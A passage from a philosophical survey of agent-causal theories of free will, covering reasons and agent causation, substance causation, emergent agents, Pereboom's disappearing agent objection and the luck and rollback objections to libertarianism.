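This is ingenious, but it doesn't explain how a motive can influence a free choice. The official's motive leaves him unable to prevent the bribe, so it still necessitates something, though something less active than asking for money. The idea doesn't help with Alice either, since she has to say something and cannot simply let the lie happen.

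O'Connor's account is closer to what is needed. Alice's wish to spare her friend explains her decision if she already had the wish and believed that lying would satisfy it, and if the intention she caused was to lie there and then in order to satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. People often decide for many reasons at once, and it is implausible that the content of the intention includes every reason. Explanations of other causal processes also don't work like this. A drought can explain why lightning caused a brush fire, but only because the dryness helped to cause the fire. On O'Connor's account, Alice's wish can explain why she caused the intention without having helped to cause anything.

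Suppose Alice also dreads the argument that telling the truth would start, and wouldn't have lied without this dread, but tells herself that she is lying for her friend's sake. If the intention she forms is to spare him, the two conditions imply that she lied to spare him. It is more natural to say that she is deceiving herself about her motive, but the account makes this hard to say.

On O'Connor's later view, reasons shape the probabilities, so Alice's motives can make a causal difference, just as the drought did even if it only made the fire more likely. But her wish and her dread both made the lie more likely, so the probabilities don't determine which reason she acted on. To determine that, O'Connor still relies on the goal that the intention contains.

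Clarke can say that an agent acted on whichever reason caused her decision, as most philosophers of action would. Agent-causalists in O'Connor's tradition worry that if reasons help to produce the choice, a critic will say that reasons produce all of it and that agent causation is just event causation. Martinez (2024), in *Rethinking Agent Causation*, suggests that acting on a reason is a basic relation that can't be analysed further. But agent-causalists already ask us to accept one unanalysed relation, between the agent and what she causes, and this adds another. Of these accounts, Clarke's seems to handle reasons best, but it leaves unexplained the law that ties the agent to her reasons.

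### Are all causes substances?

Almost everyone accepts that the sun burns skin and that water dissolves sugar, but the usual view is that these statements are shorthand and that the causes are strictly events, such as sunlight striking the skin. If so, agent causation would make free agents the only substances in nature that are causes in their own right. Clarke himself came to argue in 2003 that it would leave causation "radically disunified", with two quite different ways for a power to have its effect.

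A growing number of philosophers reject the usual view. E. J. Lowe, and Jacobs and O'Connor in joint work, hold that all causation is at bottom causation by substances, and Swinburne (2012), in *Agent Causation*, agrees that this is true even of purely physical causation. On this view, water dissolves sugar because water has the power to do so, and its contact with the sugar is only the occasion on which it exercises that power. The view fits a broadly Aristotelian picture in which things have real powers, and it opposes the tradition descending from Hume, which takes causation to be at bottom a matter of patterns among events.

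Others, including Helen Steward and Erasmus Mayr, are pluralists, who think that substances and events are equally basic causes and that neither causes anything without the other. The water dissolves the sugar only when some change in the water does too, and vice versa. Pluralism would help the agent-causalist. Alice and her recognition of her reasons could both cause her choice, just as the water and its movement both dissolve the sugar, with no special law needed to ensure that they act together. Her recognition also happens at a particular time, which answers Broad's objection. Martinez goes further and argues that agent causation is compatible with some theories on which all causes are events. He challenges traditional agent-causalists to name a difference between event causation and substance causation that matters for freedom.

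Buckareff accepts that things have real powers and argues that this counts against agent causation. When salt meets water, the salt's solubility and the water's power to dissolve salt jointly produce brine. Likewise, when Alice forms an intention, the properties that make up her reasons and her power to decide jointly produce the intention. Without these properties, Alice would cause nothing. So her properties do all the causing, and "Alice caused it" is a way of reporting what they caused. As the philosopher C. B. Martin observed, an object brings about a particular effect because of some of its properties and not others. A ball rolls because it is round, whatever its colour.

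Lowe, Mayr and Steward give versions of the opposite view, that powers belong to things and only the things act. On this view, the ball rather than its roundness does the rolling, and treating a power as the thing that acts mistakes a feature of an object for another object. Both sides agree, however, that Alice couldn't decide without her powers and that the powers wouldn't exist without Alice. For balls and salt, it is hard to see why it matters which description we prefer. An agent-causalist thinks it matters a great deal in Alice's case, because whether she or something in her controls what she does depends on it. It would take a further argument to show that she has control on one description but not on the other.

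If all substances are basic causes, agent causation is no longer odd, but electrons are basic causes too. Suppose that nothing determines which way an electron will go, and that the electron causes itself to go left. It is then the source of what it does, much as Alice is the source of her lie, yet nobody thinks that electrons have free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the important difference may be that Alice acts for a purpose. O'Connor can easily agree, since he describes an agent's power as the power to cause an intention in order to satisfy a desire or achieve an aim, and electrons have no aims.

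But agent-causalists originally said that free agents differ from everything else by being the ultimate sources of what they do. If purpose makes the difference, a rival can ask why purpose isn't enough, since compatibilists also think that Alice has aims and sees more than one way of pursuing them. The agent-causalist can answer that free will requires both purpose and being the source. The electron example doesn't refute this answer, because it shows only that being an undetermined source isn't sufficient. But it also means that the general theory of substance causation, even if it is true, does not explain what is special about people.

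### Emergent agents

Human beings consist of particles, so one may ask how Alice could have a power that isn't just the combined powers of her parts. One answer is that she has an immaterial soul. In *Dualist and agent-causal theories*, O'Connor describes philosophers who explain agent causation only by contrasting it with causation in impersonal physical systems, and who argue mainly that the apparent differences between the two strongly suggest mind-body dualism. Several recent writers try to keep the contrast without the soul by saying that the agent is emergent, meaning that she depends on her parts but has causal powers that do not derive from theirs.

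In *Agent-Causation and supervenience*, Rigato proposes that people and other complex animals have an "emergent self", a system within the organism that has a unified conscious point of view and can move the body at will. She accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that the mind never changes without some change in the brain. Supervenience relates the mind and brain at a single time, so it doesn't prevent the self that depends on the brain now from influencing what the brain does next, provided that the brain's present state leaves more than one continuation open. But Rigato has to give up the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause.

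Morales (2023), in *Emergent agent causation*, explains further what makes a substance emergent. The mass of a table is a mathematical function of the masses of its molecules, and once we fix the table's mass, volume, density and so on, we have fixed everything it can do, so the table as a whole adds nothing. An emergent substance is a lasting organisation of states and events, but its behaviour is not a function of them in this way. The states and events leave open several ways things could go, and the whole narrows these down. On this view, Alice's thoughts and feelings allow either answer, and Alice, the organised whole to which they belong, selects one.

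Morales recognizes that emergence alone is not enough for libertarian freedom, because an emergent agent might still obey laws that settle everything she does, or at least the chances of what she does. So he requires that no law fixes which possibility she selects. Here he differs most sharply from O'Connor, who allows the agent's choices to follow the probabilities given by physics. Morales thinks this leaves O'Connor's agent without real control, but O'Connor's view is easier to fit with what physicists believe. Morales treats the existence of emergent substances as an empirical question.

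Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) make a related claim in *Only what exists can cause*. They apply integrated information theory, which identifies the physical basis of consciousness with whatever part of the brain has the most cause-effect power as a unified whole. They argue that only such a whole truly exists and that only what exists can cause anything, so we cause our willed actions and our neurons do not. Like agent causation, this view holds that a person can be a cause when her parts are not. But it depends on a disputed theory of consciousness and a very demanding idea of existence, which few agent-causalists have needed.

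### Agent causation without indeterminism

Most agent-causalists are libertarians, and many build the denial of determinism into their definition of agent causation. Ned Markosian argued in 1999 that they don't have to. He thinks an agent can cause an action that earlier events also cause, and that the action can be free because she caused it, even if the events made it inevitable.

Markosian asks us to imagine a woman who has repeatedly done the right thing through her own agent causation. Over the years these actions form her character, until it compels her to do right every time. It would be strange to say that her good deeds are no longer free, or that she deserves no credit for them. Reid discussed a similar case, in which an ancient author praised Cato as good because he could not be otherwise. Reid objected that this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his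 existence was. Markosian's example suits his purpose better because the woman formed her own character.

Libertarians can accept that the woman is responsible. Kane would hold someone responsible if her earlier undetermined choices had formed her character. But libertarians reject the stronger claim that she could be responsible even if determinism held throughout, so that events before her birth settled even the first choices that shaped her. According to Markosian, she would still be free as long as she also caused those choices. Chisholm would answer that if causes beyond her power settled a choice, it was never up to her, even if she also caused it.

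The bare idea of a person causing something doesn't settle whether agent causation is compatible with determinism. If Murray is right about O'Connor, O'Connor's account settles this only by definition. An agent-causalist who wants to rule out determinism therefore needs something like the Consequence Argument or the requirement that we be the ultimate source of our choices. Someone who rejects both, perhaps because Lewis's view of the laws of nature persuaded her, could believe that Alice was the agent cause of her lie even though the state of the world ten million years ago made it inevitable.

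## Whether events alone could give an agent control

Agent-causal theories posit a relation between a person and her choices that many philosophers find obscure. Event-causal libertarians think they can avoid this problem by relying only on ordinary causation between events. The main positive argument for agent causation is that their theory leaves Alice without control over which answer she gives.

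### The cheaper theory

The simplest version of event-causal libertarianism adds indeterminism to a compatibilist account of control. A compatibilist might say that Alice controls her answer because she understands moral reasons and her own reasons cause the answer in the right way. The event-causal libertarian agrees, and adds that until she decided, there was some chance that her reasons would not cause the lie.

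Christopher Franklin calls this "minimal libertarianism" and argues that control depends on opportunities as well as abilities. In a deterministic world, Alice could still have a general ability to tell the truth, just as a sleeping person can still have the ability to speak French, but she would have no opportunity to use it. On his view, indeterminism gives her the opportunity, and so more control. Clarke, reviewing *A Minimal Libertarianism*, replies that a change in someone's control need not be an increase, and that an increase might still be too small for free will.

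Alfred Mele worked out a version that keeps chance out of the decision itself. Chance may affect which beliefs come to mind while Alice deliberates, but her judgement about what is best can then determine what she decides. But a thought that happened to occur to her could then make her lie inevitable, and incompatibilists usually object to that.

Kane places the indeterminism in the decision itself, at least for the "self-forming" choices that shape a person's character. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to work must choose between helping the victim of an assault and hurrying on. The strength of her effort to resist temptation is indeterminate, much as a particle has no exact position and momentum at once, so nothing determines whether the effort will succeed. Kane compares her to a man who tries to shatter a glass tabletop by hitting it. Even if it was undetermined whether the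 glass would break, the man may well be responsible for breaking it, because he did what he was trying to do.

This covers the businesswoman if she stops to help, but if she hurries on, she has failed at what she was trying to do. Kane therefore proposed that she makes two efforts at once, one to choose to help and one to choose to go on to work, so whichever choice she makes, one of her efforts succeeds.

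The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to this. People try to make up their minds, but it is unclear what trying to make one particular choice would involve, and trying to make two incompatible choices at once seems irrational. More seriously, the man is responsible for the broken table only if he hit it freely, so the businesswoman's efforts must be free too. Kane replies that her earlier free choices influenced them, but that cannot be true of the first such efforts in her life. Kane says that people are responsible for those as well, and points out that they generally endorse the choice that results. But endorsing a choice afterwards cannot have made the effort free.

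### Ralph's torn decision

Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, starts from what he calls torn decisions and does not appeal to special efforts. In a torn decision, a person has reasons for several options, feels torn about which is best, and decides without resolving the conflict. He thinks most of us make several a day, such as whether to have eggs or cereal. In his best-known example, Ralph must choose between staying in Mayberry, where he could marry Robbi Anna and manage a local restaurant, and moving to New York, where he hopes to play for the Giants and star on Broadway. He is equally drawn to both, and he just decides on New York.

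Balaguer argues that Ralph controlled his choice if the chances really were about even when Ralph chose and nothing outside his conscious reasons and thinking influenced which way he went. In that case, Ralph chose consciously and on purpose, the choice came from his own reasons, and nothing made him do it. The indeterminism protects Ralph's control rather than creating it, by ruling out hidden influences such as an unconscious compulsion that tips the balance.

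Balaguer thinks only science can show whether real torn decisions are like this. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he develops the libertarian theory without necessarily endorsing it.

### The disappearing agent

Pereboom thinks that Ralph's case shows what is wrong with event-causal libertarianism. His argument, which he restates in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, goes like this when applied to Ralph:

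1. Ralph's motives for moving and for staying are equally strong, so the events that might cause his decision make both decisions equally probable.
2. Those events therefore do not settle which decision occurs.
3. According to event-causal libertarianism, only events are causes, so nothing else settles it either.
4. So neither Ralph nor anything about Ralph settles which decision occurs.
5. Responsibility for a decision requires that kind of control, so Ralph is not responsible for his.

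Ralph "disappears" just when we expect him to do something. Clarke suggested that "fading agent" would be a better name than "disappearing agent", since Pereboom allows that Ralph still makes a decision.

Even odds make the problem easier to see, but Pereboom doesn't think it depends on them. If Alice has an 80 per cent chance of lying, her reasons favour the lie but don't settle whether she will tell it, so the question of what does settle it remains.

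### What it is to settle something

On Pereboom's definition, an agent settles which of her options occurs if and only if she determines which one occurs and makes the difference as to which one does. The definition doesn't require the determining to be causal, but event-causal libertarians will take it to be, because they think all control is causal. Settling is also direct, so although Alice may influence her answer by gathering evidence or weighing reasons, she doesn't settle it that way. She normally thinks about whether to lie, not about whether to decide to lie, so she settles what she decides by settling what to do.

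Settling does not require indeterminism. In a deterministic world, a person's reasons determine what she does, and it is often true that she would have acted differently if her reasons had been different. This is not true of Frankfurt's Jones, because Black would have made him lie whatever his reasons were. Pereboom handles this case with an idea from Carolina Sartorio. Jones's reasons caused his lie, but their absence would not have caused it, since Black would also have had to step in. Pereboom concludes that a person settles whether an action occurs if certain reasons of hers cause it and the absence of those reasons would not have caused it.

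Taken literally, this condition is too weak for Pereboom's purpose. Ralph's longing for Broadway helped to cause his decision, and the absence of that longing would not have caused it, so Ralph seems to have settled the matter. Pereboom could reply that the longing made a difference but did not determine the decision, since it might have failed to cause it. But the same is true of agent causes. If Ralph is an agent cause, his presence with all his powers does not guarantee that he will choose New York; only his using his power in favour of New York does. An event-causal libertarian can likewise say that Ralph's longing does not guarantee the decision until it causes it.

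The two accounts still differ. If Ralph is an agent cause, the same thing, Ralph, would have caused either decision. If only events are causes, one set of desires would have caused the move and another would have caused him to stay, and nothing chooses between the two sets. This natural intuition seems to be behind the argument, but it concerns who or what does the choosing, and the definition of settling doesn't fully capture it.

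### "By deciding, he settles it"

Mele and Laura Ekstrom object that event-causal libertarians never said that events make decisions. Mele points out that a basketball player, not his beliefs and intentions, sinks free throws. Pereboom agrees that event-causal libertarians can say this. But according to their theory, what makes it true that the player sank the shot is that events in him caused it. The same problem arises once we describe Ralph's decision in terms of such events.

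Balaguer replies that Ralph's conscious choice is itself the event that settles where he will live. Clarke defends a similar idea in more detail in *Free Will, Agent Causation, and "Disappearing Agents"*. Nothing before the moment of decision settles whether Alice decides to lie, and once she decides, nothing is left to settle. Since she makes the decision, she settles the question, in the ordinary English sense of resolving it conclusively.

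Pereboom accepts that people use the word this way, but he uses it to mean an exercise of control. Event-causal libertarians think we control things by causing them, and a decision does not cause itself. When we look for the cause of Ralph's decision, we find his evenly balanced desires again.

Clarke answers this too, by supposing that a decision is the causing of an intention by reasons, rather than something that reasons cause. On this view, Alice causes an intention to lie, and her causing it consists in her reasons causing it. Her reasons might not have caused that intention, so they don't settle whether she decides to lie. She settles it by deciding. A committee can likewise settle a question by voting, even though its members' prior opinions left the result open. So Clarke rejects the assumption that Alice can settle only what the events that make up her causing have already settled.

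Pereboom objects that on this picture Alice does not cause her decision, so her control over it is not causal. But the same is true on O'Connor's theory, where a decision is an agent's causing of an intention and nothing causes that causing. If the objection works, O'Connor, a leading agent-causalist, is a non-causalist about decisions. Pereboom accepts that the two views belong together, and adapts a suggestion of Chisholm's to give agent-causalists a better view. On this view, when Alice causes her arm to go up, she also causes the event of her causing it, and that event is her decision. An event-causal libertarian could say that her reasons cause her decision in the same way, but if they don't settle whether her arm goes up, they don't settle whether she decides to raise it.

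Balaguer now thinks he can accept Pereboom's use of the word "control". On Balaguer's view, Ralph may lack the kind of control that requires agent causation, but he has another kind that is worth wanting. Pereboom will object that this kind isn't enough for Ralph to deserve blame. Balaguer replies that there are several kinds of responsibility, and that which one is the real kind depends on what ordinary people mean by the word. But if we punish someone because he deserves it, we need to know whether the control he had could justify the punishment, and we can't learn that from a survey of how people use "responsible".

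### Can a desire stand in for the agent?

In 2014 Franklin tried to find an event or state that could play the agent's part. His working hypothesis, which comes from David Velleman, is that a person's desire to act on the strongest reasons can do this. Runyan, in *Events, agents, and settling whether and how one intervenes*, explains the proposal with Franklin's example of a thief who has reasons to steal and reasons not to. When the thief comes to think that he has more reason not to steal, this desire adds its force to his motives for not stealing, and that counts as the thief throwing his weight behind them at the moment he decides.

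Ralph is a problem for this proposal because he doesn't think he has stronger reasons for either option. Runyan suggests adding a desire just to go for one option and stop hesitating, but this desire explains only why Ralph chooses something, not why he chooses New York.

Runyan raises a deeper problem. On Franklin's theory, nothing determines whether the thief's desire to act on the strongest reasons will add its force. If the thief controls whether it does, some state that stands in for him must settle this by adding a further force, and then something must settle whether that force comes into play, and so on without end. If he doesn't control it, it is hard to see how we can blame him for failing to intervene. Runyan thinks that agent-causalists avoid this problem because a person who settles what her body does thereby settles whether and how she intervenes. O'Connor similarly claims that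 an agent needs no second act to control her causing of an intention. But an event-causal libertarian can ask why his own account may not stop the regress in the same way.

Franklin still thinks that Pereboom's argument fails, but he worries about another, which he calls the "It Ain't Me" argument. According to this argument, if only events cause a decision, a person determines it herself only if she is identical to some of those events. Franklin finds problems with saying that she is, and with saying that some of her attitudes speak for her. He doesn't endorse the argument, but he thinks nobody has answered it yet, so he regards event-causal libertarianism as uncertain.

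This problem does not depend on chance, so it affects compatibilists who explain agency by events as much as libertarians. Franklin states his conclusion in his title, *If Anyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist, Then Everyone Should Be an Agent-Causalist*. Taggart (2025) uses a variant of the "It Ain't Me" argument to defend the libertarian view in *Supporting an agent-causal libertarian account of free will*. Clarke replies to Franklin that a whole process of events may make up a person's deciding without any one of them standing in for her, and that her deciding would be no less real.

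### How much the argument proves

Even if every step of Pereboom's argument is sound, it does not show that free will requires agent causation. He accepts that non-causal libertarians avoid it too. His separate objection to them is that, for example, Ginet says an agent makes her action happen, which sounds like causing it. Pereboom is also undecided about whether the argument works against the view that Alice really is a cause and that her causing is wholly made up of events but does not reduce to them. A libertarian persuaded by the argument could adopt that view and still believe that everything Alice does consists of events.

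The argument does show that event-causal theories leave something out. They can explain why Alice might have lied, why she might have told the truth, and why either answer would have been her own, but they give her no further part in choosing between the two. Clarke thinks she needs no further part, because deciding is itself choosing. Someone who already believes that we must be the ultimate sources of our choices will probably disagree, but the argument relies on that belief more than it supports it.

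A similar objection applies to theories of action in general, including deterministic ones. Velleman complained that in the usual story, events take place inside a person but nobody does anything. Pereboom has some sympathy with this objection but thinks it is weaker. A determinist can say that motives almost never balance exactly, and that when they do, a person can use something like a mental coin toss. If action turns out to require agent causation, Pereboom can accept Markosian's kind, which is compatible with determinism.

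He thinks that people probably don't have the libertarian kind of agent-causal power, so the argument leads him to scepticism about responsibility. An agent-causal libertarian can instead start from the premise that people are responsible and infer that they have the power, but then she needs independent grounds for that premise.

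## The objection that undetermined choices are luck

Pereboom thinks that free choices would need agent causes, because events alone leave it open which choice occurs. Some critics of libertarianism think that agent causes would not help. They say that if nothing before the moment of decision determines whether Alice lies, then it is luck that she lies, whatever sort of cause her decision has. If they are right and the Consequence Argument is also sound, free will is impossible.

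Nearly every form of the objection claims first that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck or chance, and second that nobody controls a matter of luck well enough to be free and responsible. Replies differ over which claim to reject.

### Hobart and the articles in *Mind*

David Hume held that an act that isn't necessitated has no cause and happens by chance. R. E. Hobart developed this idea in the journal *Mind* in 1934. He took libertarians to believe that a person's willing causes her act and that nothing causes her willing. He thought such an act would be no more hers than if her legs suddenly carried her somewhere she didn't want to go.

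J. J. C. Smart argued in *Mind* in 1961 that there is no third theory between determinism and indeterminism for libertarians to hold. In a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Free Will as Involving Indeterminacy and Inconceivable Without It*, he defines determinism as "unbroken causal continuity" in the universe and indeterminism as the view that "pure chance" reigns to some extent. These are contradictories, so one of them must be true. *Mind* published so many versions of this reasoning that van Inwagen named it the *Mind* argument.

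Hobart's version fails if a cause can produce its effect without making it inevitable, as Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1971 and most philosophers now accept. Smart's two options cover every case, but only if "pure chance" means only the absence of determinism. That leaves open whether a person can control something that happens by chance in this sense.

In 1983 van Inwagen described a machine with a button, a red light and a green light. Pressing the button makes one of the lights flash, and nothing determines which. He argued that whoever presses it has no choice about the colour. Similarly, suppose that Alice's wish to spare her friend might or might not lead her to lie. If she has no choice about having the wish, and none about whether it leads to the lie, then by van Inwagen's rule Beta she has no choice about lying. So the rule that seemed to help incompatibilists against Lewis can also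 be used against libertarians.

### Two worlds that are alike until the choice

Alfred Mele tells a second story about the goddess Diana. This time she is a libertarian who wants to create free and rational people, and she makes them able to decide against their best judgement. One of them, Joe, judges that he should do something and decides to do it. If his decision is free in the libertarian sense, then in another possible world with the same past and laws, Joe decides otherwise at that moment. Joe's earlier character, abilities and thoughts can't account for the difference, since they are the same in both worlds. Diana begins to suspect that the difference is just luck.

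Widerker and Schnall (2015), in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, spell out the argument. If the difference between the two worlds is just luck, and luck rules out control, then Joe doesn't act freely in the other world. But the libertarians Mele has in mind think a free agent must have been able to do something else *freely*. So on their view, Joe's decision in the actual world isn't free either.

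In 2013 Mele restated the problem without the word "luck", because the word had distracted his critics. In his example, Bob's job is to flip a coin at exactly noon to start a football game. Carl has bet that the flip will be late and offers Bob a bribe. Bob tries as hard as he can to resist, but at noon he decides to cheat, pretends to look for the coin and flips it at 12:02. Everything he did beforehand made the honest decision more likely. Mele asks libertarians to explain how Bob had enough control over the decision to deserve blame for it, though he doesn't claim to have proved that Bob is blameless.

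### The rollback argument

In 2000 van Inwagen found a new use for his idea of God replaying history. He supposed that nothing determines whether Alice will lie, and that God replays the minute before her answer many times. To illustrate, Buchak supposes that Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000. The proportion falls each time and seems to be settling near 30 per cent.

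A biased coin with a 30 per cent chance of landing heads behaves this way. In about 19 out of 20 runs, the proportion of heads will be within about 9 percentage points of 30 after 100 tosses and within about 1 point after 10,000. So anyone watching Alice would conclude that she has a 30 per cent chance of lying each time. Van Inwagen imagines an even split over 726 replays and thinks we could not escape the impression that the result of the 727th will be due to chance. The 727th replay is no different from the others or from Alice's original decision. According to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, whether the original decision was random can't depend on whether God later replays it, so it was random even if God never does.

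Buchak sets out the argument with three premises:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies would very probably settle on a definite number as the replays went on.
2. If it would settle, then lying had a definite chance before she chose, equal to that number.
3. If an act has a definite chance beforehand, it isn't free.

Van Inwagen aimed the argument at agent causation in particular. If Alice can lie only by agent-causing a certain event in her brain, and nothing determines whether she will cause it, then she will cause it in some replays and not in others. In a later example, quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, Marie agent-causes the crucial brain event in 30 per cent of the replays and doesn't in the other 70. Appealing to agent causation therefore replaces the question of why Alice lied with the question of why she caused the lie, and the answer looks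 just as chancy.

To support the step from chance to lack of freedom, van Inwagen imagines knowing a secret that would ruin a friend's election campaign. God has told him there is a 43 per cent chance he will tell the press and a 57 per cent chance he will keep quiet. He couldn't in good conscience promise to keep quiet. But he says that people who think they are able to do something are in a position to promise to do it, so he shouldn't think he is able to keep quiet.

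Widerker and Schnall reply that someone who hasn't decided how to vote can't promise her vote to a friend's candidate either, although voting for the candidate is clearly in her power. Van Inwagen later changed the example so that even after he made the promise, it would be undetermined whether he kept it. Widerker and Schnall answer that anyone who makes a promise might later decide to break it, and people still make promises. According to *A New Role for Rollbacks*, van Inwagen has conceded that the promising argument has severe problems. Without it, the third premise depends largely on the impression the replays are supposed to give.

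Van Inwagen is convinced that people have free will, so he believes the argument has a flaw that he can't find, and he calls free will a mystery.

### Would the proportions settle?

Buchak rejects the first premise. Van Inwagen evidently expects the proportion to settle because of the law of large numbers, but this law applies only to trials that each have the same definite chance of a given result. The argument was meant to show that Alice's choice has a definite chance, so it cannot assume this.

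The story also allows a series of replays in which the proportion of lies never settles. Alice might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900 and so on. She would have lied in 10 per cent of the replays after 10 of them, 91 per cent after 100, 9.1 per cent after 1,000 and 90.9 per cent after 10,000. If free choices have no definite chances, this series is not even unlikely. Agent-causal libertarians could therefore say that agent-caused events, unlike coin tosses, have no definite chance of happening beforehand.

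In *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, Schlosser agrees that van Inwagen has not established the first premise, but thinks that libertarians are committed to something close to it. Suppose Alice thinks that her reasons for honesty greatly outweigh her reasons for lying. If she is rational, the weightier reasons must tend to influence her more. Schlosser can't see how reasons could influence an undetermined choice except by making it more or less likely. So there must be some chance that she will lie. That chance may have no exact value, but a chance of about 30 per cent threatens her freedom as much as a chance of exactly 30 per cent.

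This shows that Buchak's answer brings back Chisholm's difficulty in explaining how motives affect free choices. But it doesn't refute her, since Schlosser has shown only that he knows of no other way for reasons to exert influence.

Pruss (2022) objects to using the replays as evidence. He argues that the other possible patterns would either count against Alice's control or be neutral. A result can count against her control only if some other result would count in favor of it, so a mixture of lies and honest answers can't count against it. But van Inwagen could drop the claim that the replays are evidence and say that they only illustrate what it means for a choice to be undetermined.

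### The agent's causing as her control

Some agent-causal libertarians accept that Alice's choice has a definite chance and deny that this makes it unfree. Griffith (2010), in *Why agent-caused actions are not lucky*, argues that the worry about luck is not fundamentally about a lack of explanation. O'Connor and Clarke's agent-causal theories suggest the same answer to van Inwagen. On this view, Alice causes a lie in some replays and an honest answer in others, and in each case her causing it is her control over it. The machine's operator, by contrast, presses the button but does not control which light comes on.

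Van Inwagen asks what controls whether Alice causes the lie. O'Connor's earlier reply, that she needs no second act to control the first, applies here too. Schlosser finds this reply credible but sees a drawback. He says we can see why being moved by her own reasons gives a person some control, whereas agent-causalists simply stipulate that agent causation is control. Even if we grant this, they haven't explained why it is control.

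Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, argue that an agent-causalist can't have both control of this kind and definite chances. Suppose Alice has an even chance of lying and God replays her choice twice. The four possible patterns are two lies, a lie then the truth, the truth then a lie, and two truths. Nothing favours any pattern over the others, and two of the four contain one lie and one truth, so an even split is twice as likely as two lies. But if Alice settles what happens in each replay, she also settles which pattern occurs and therefore the proportion of lies, so the chances explain nothing.

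O'Connor can say that the chances measure how strongly Alice's reasons incline her, and that she can always resist. But then it is puzzling that her free choices fit the chances so well. *A New Role for Rollbacks* makes a related point about the ability to do otherwise. If Alice has a 30 per cent chance of lying each time, it is practically impossible that she will lie in more than 40 per cent of 10,000 replays. The paper argues that if she can't depart much from the overall pattern, her ability to do otherwise in a single replay isn't the ability that free will requires. Actual people never face the same choice 10,000 times, so O'Connor may not find this troubling. But the argument gives agent-causalists a reason to follow Buchak and deny that free choices have definite chances.

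### Chance before the choice and chance after it

Franklin argues that van Inwagen's machine puts the indeterminism in the wrong place, because the operator has already acted when chance determines the colour of the light. Franklin puts the indeterminism between Alice's reasons and her choice. Her upbringing, character and desires don't determine what she will do, but once she chooses to lie, the choice can guarantee the lie. An undetermined choice is therefore one that nothing *else* has settled, and it doesn't follow that Alice lacks control over it. He thinks Kane invites the luck objection by placing indeterminism between an effort and the resulting choice, since someone who has made her best effort and must wait for the outcome does seem to depend on luck.

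Van Inwagen also asked how Alice could be able to lie and able to tell the truth if chance settles which she does. Franklin answers that a person is able to do something if she does it in a suitable range of possible situations where the laws are the same and she is much the same. Alice lies in many of these situations and tells the truth in many others, so she has both abilities. Franklin adds that the replays only describe what libertarians believe "in a rather colorful way".

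Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, accepts this account of abilities but doubts that it answers the objection. He cites Schlosser, who thinks that Alice also needs to be able to select which of her two abilities to use. This is close to Pereboom's point about Ralph. Franklin can reply, as Clarke did to Pereboom, that choosing *is* selecting. So Franklin's account answers the machine case but not the disappearing agent objection.

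### Does the objection assume what it must prove?

Widerker and Schnall accuse the critics of equating "not determined" with "random". Libertarians think that an undetermined event can be either a random occurrence or something a person does. On Widerker and Schnall's non-causal theory, Alice makes her decision for the sake of some goal, but she doesn't cause it.

They reject Mele's assumption that Joe lacked control if nothing earlier explains why he decided one way and not the other. Suppose a man in a jeweller's shop is torn between stealing a necklace and leaving it, and he steals it. Perhaps nothing about him beforehand explains why he stole it rather than not. But if he decided deliberately, knew that it was wrong and could have refrained, he still seems blameworthy. Bob, too, decided to cheat, whether he changed his mind or gave in to temptation. He wasn't waiting at noon to see whether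 his efforts had worked.

Neil Levy tries to connect explanation to control. He argues that someone responsible for stealing the necklace is responsible for stealing it *rather than* leaving it, so an account of his responsibility must explain why he did one rather than the other. Widerker and Schnall point out that these are different things to explain. What he knew and what he was able to do can explain why he is to blame for stealing rather than refraining, but not why he stole.

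Other libertarians say that undetermined choices can have explanations of this "rather than" kind. Untreated bubonic plague kills 50 to 90 per cent of patients, and tetracycline reduces this to 5 to 10 per cent. The drug can explain why a patient lived rather than died, even though it didn't guarantee that she would. But it still seems partly a matter of luck that she was not among the few who die despite treatment. So showing that a choice has an explanation doesn't show that it is free of luck.

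Widerker and Schnall are right that a proof of incoherence can't start from the assumption that everything undetermined is random, but Mele's question about Bob doesn't depend on that assumption. Widerker and Schnall answer it by appealing to how deciding feels, and admit that the feeling may be misleading. The feeling helps us understand what libertarians mean by a free act, but it doesn't show whether Bob had the control it suggests.

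### Shabo's argument without "luck" or "chance"

Laura Ekstrom objects that van Inwagen uses "chance" in two senses. If it means having a probability below one, undetermined acts are chancy, but we have no reason to think they are unfree. If it means happening without purpose, chancy acts may well be unfree, but undetermined acts needn't be chancy. Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* avoids the words "chance" and "luck".

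Clara can accept a bet by turning the key of a machine, which will then light up red or white with equal probability. Without her knowledge, scientists put a device in her head during a root canal. The device has a 50% chance of activating. If it activates, it scrambles her brain signals and makes her equally likely to choose to turn the key or not to. By coincidence, if it doesn't activate, her own deliberation also makes the two choices equally likely. So there are four equally probable outcomes, depending on whether the device activates and whether she turns the key.

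Shabo argues as follows:

1. Once Clara has turned the key, it isn't up to her which light comes on.
2. If the device activates, her choice to turn the key is no more up to her than the colour of the light.
3. If the device doesn't activate, her choice is no more up to her than if it does.

So it isn't up to Clara whether she turns the key, even when her choice comes from her own deliberation.

The third premise is the contentious one. Shabo supports it by imagining that we watch hundreds of replays. Clara's brain just before the choice is in an equivalent state whether or not the device has activated, and the same two choices are possible. A libertarian can say that when the device stays off, Clara makes up her own mind for her own reasons. Shabo replies that this shows that she acts, and why, but not that it was up to her which set of reasons she would act on.

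This is a good argument against libertarians who explain control entirely by reasons. Agent-causalists can reject the third premise, because they think that Clara causes her choice when the device is off and that the device causes it when it's on. Two processes can start from equivalent states and still differ in what produces the result. Shabo thinks that merely positing another kind of cause doesn't turn a random outcome into an exercise of free will. Schlosser, though unsympathetic to agent causation, thinks this is uncharitable, because agent-causalists do identify a difference. He says they leave that difference unexplained.

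### Small beginnings

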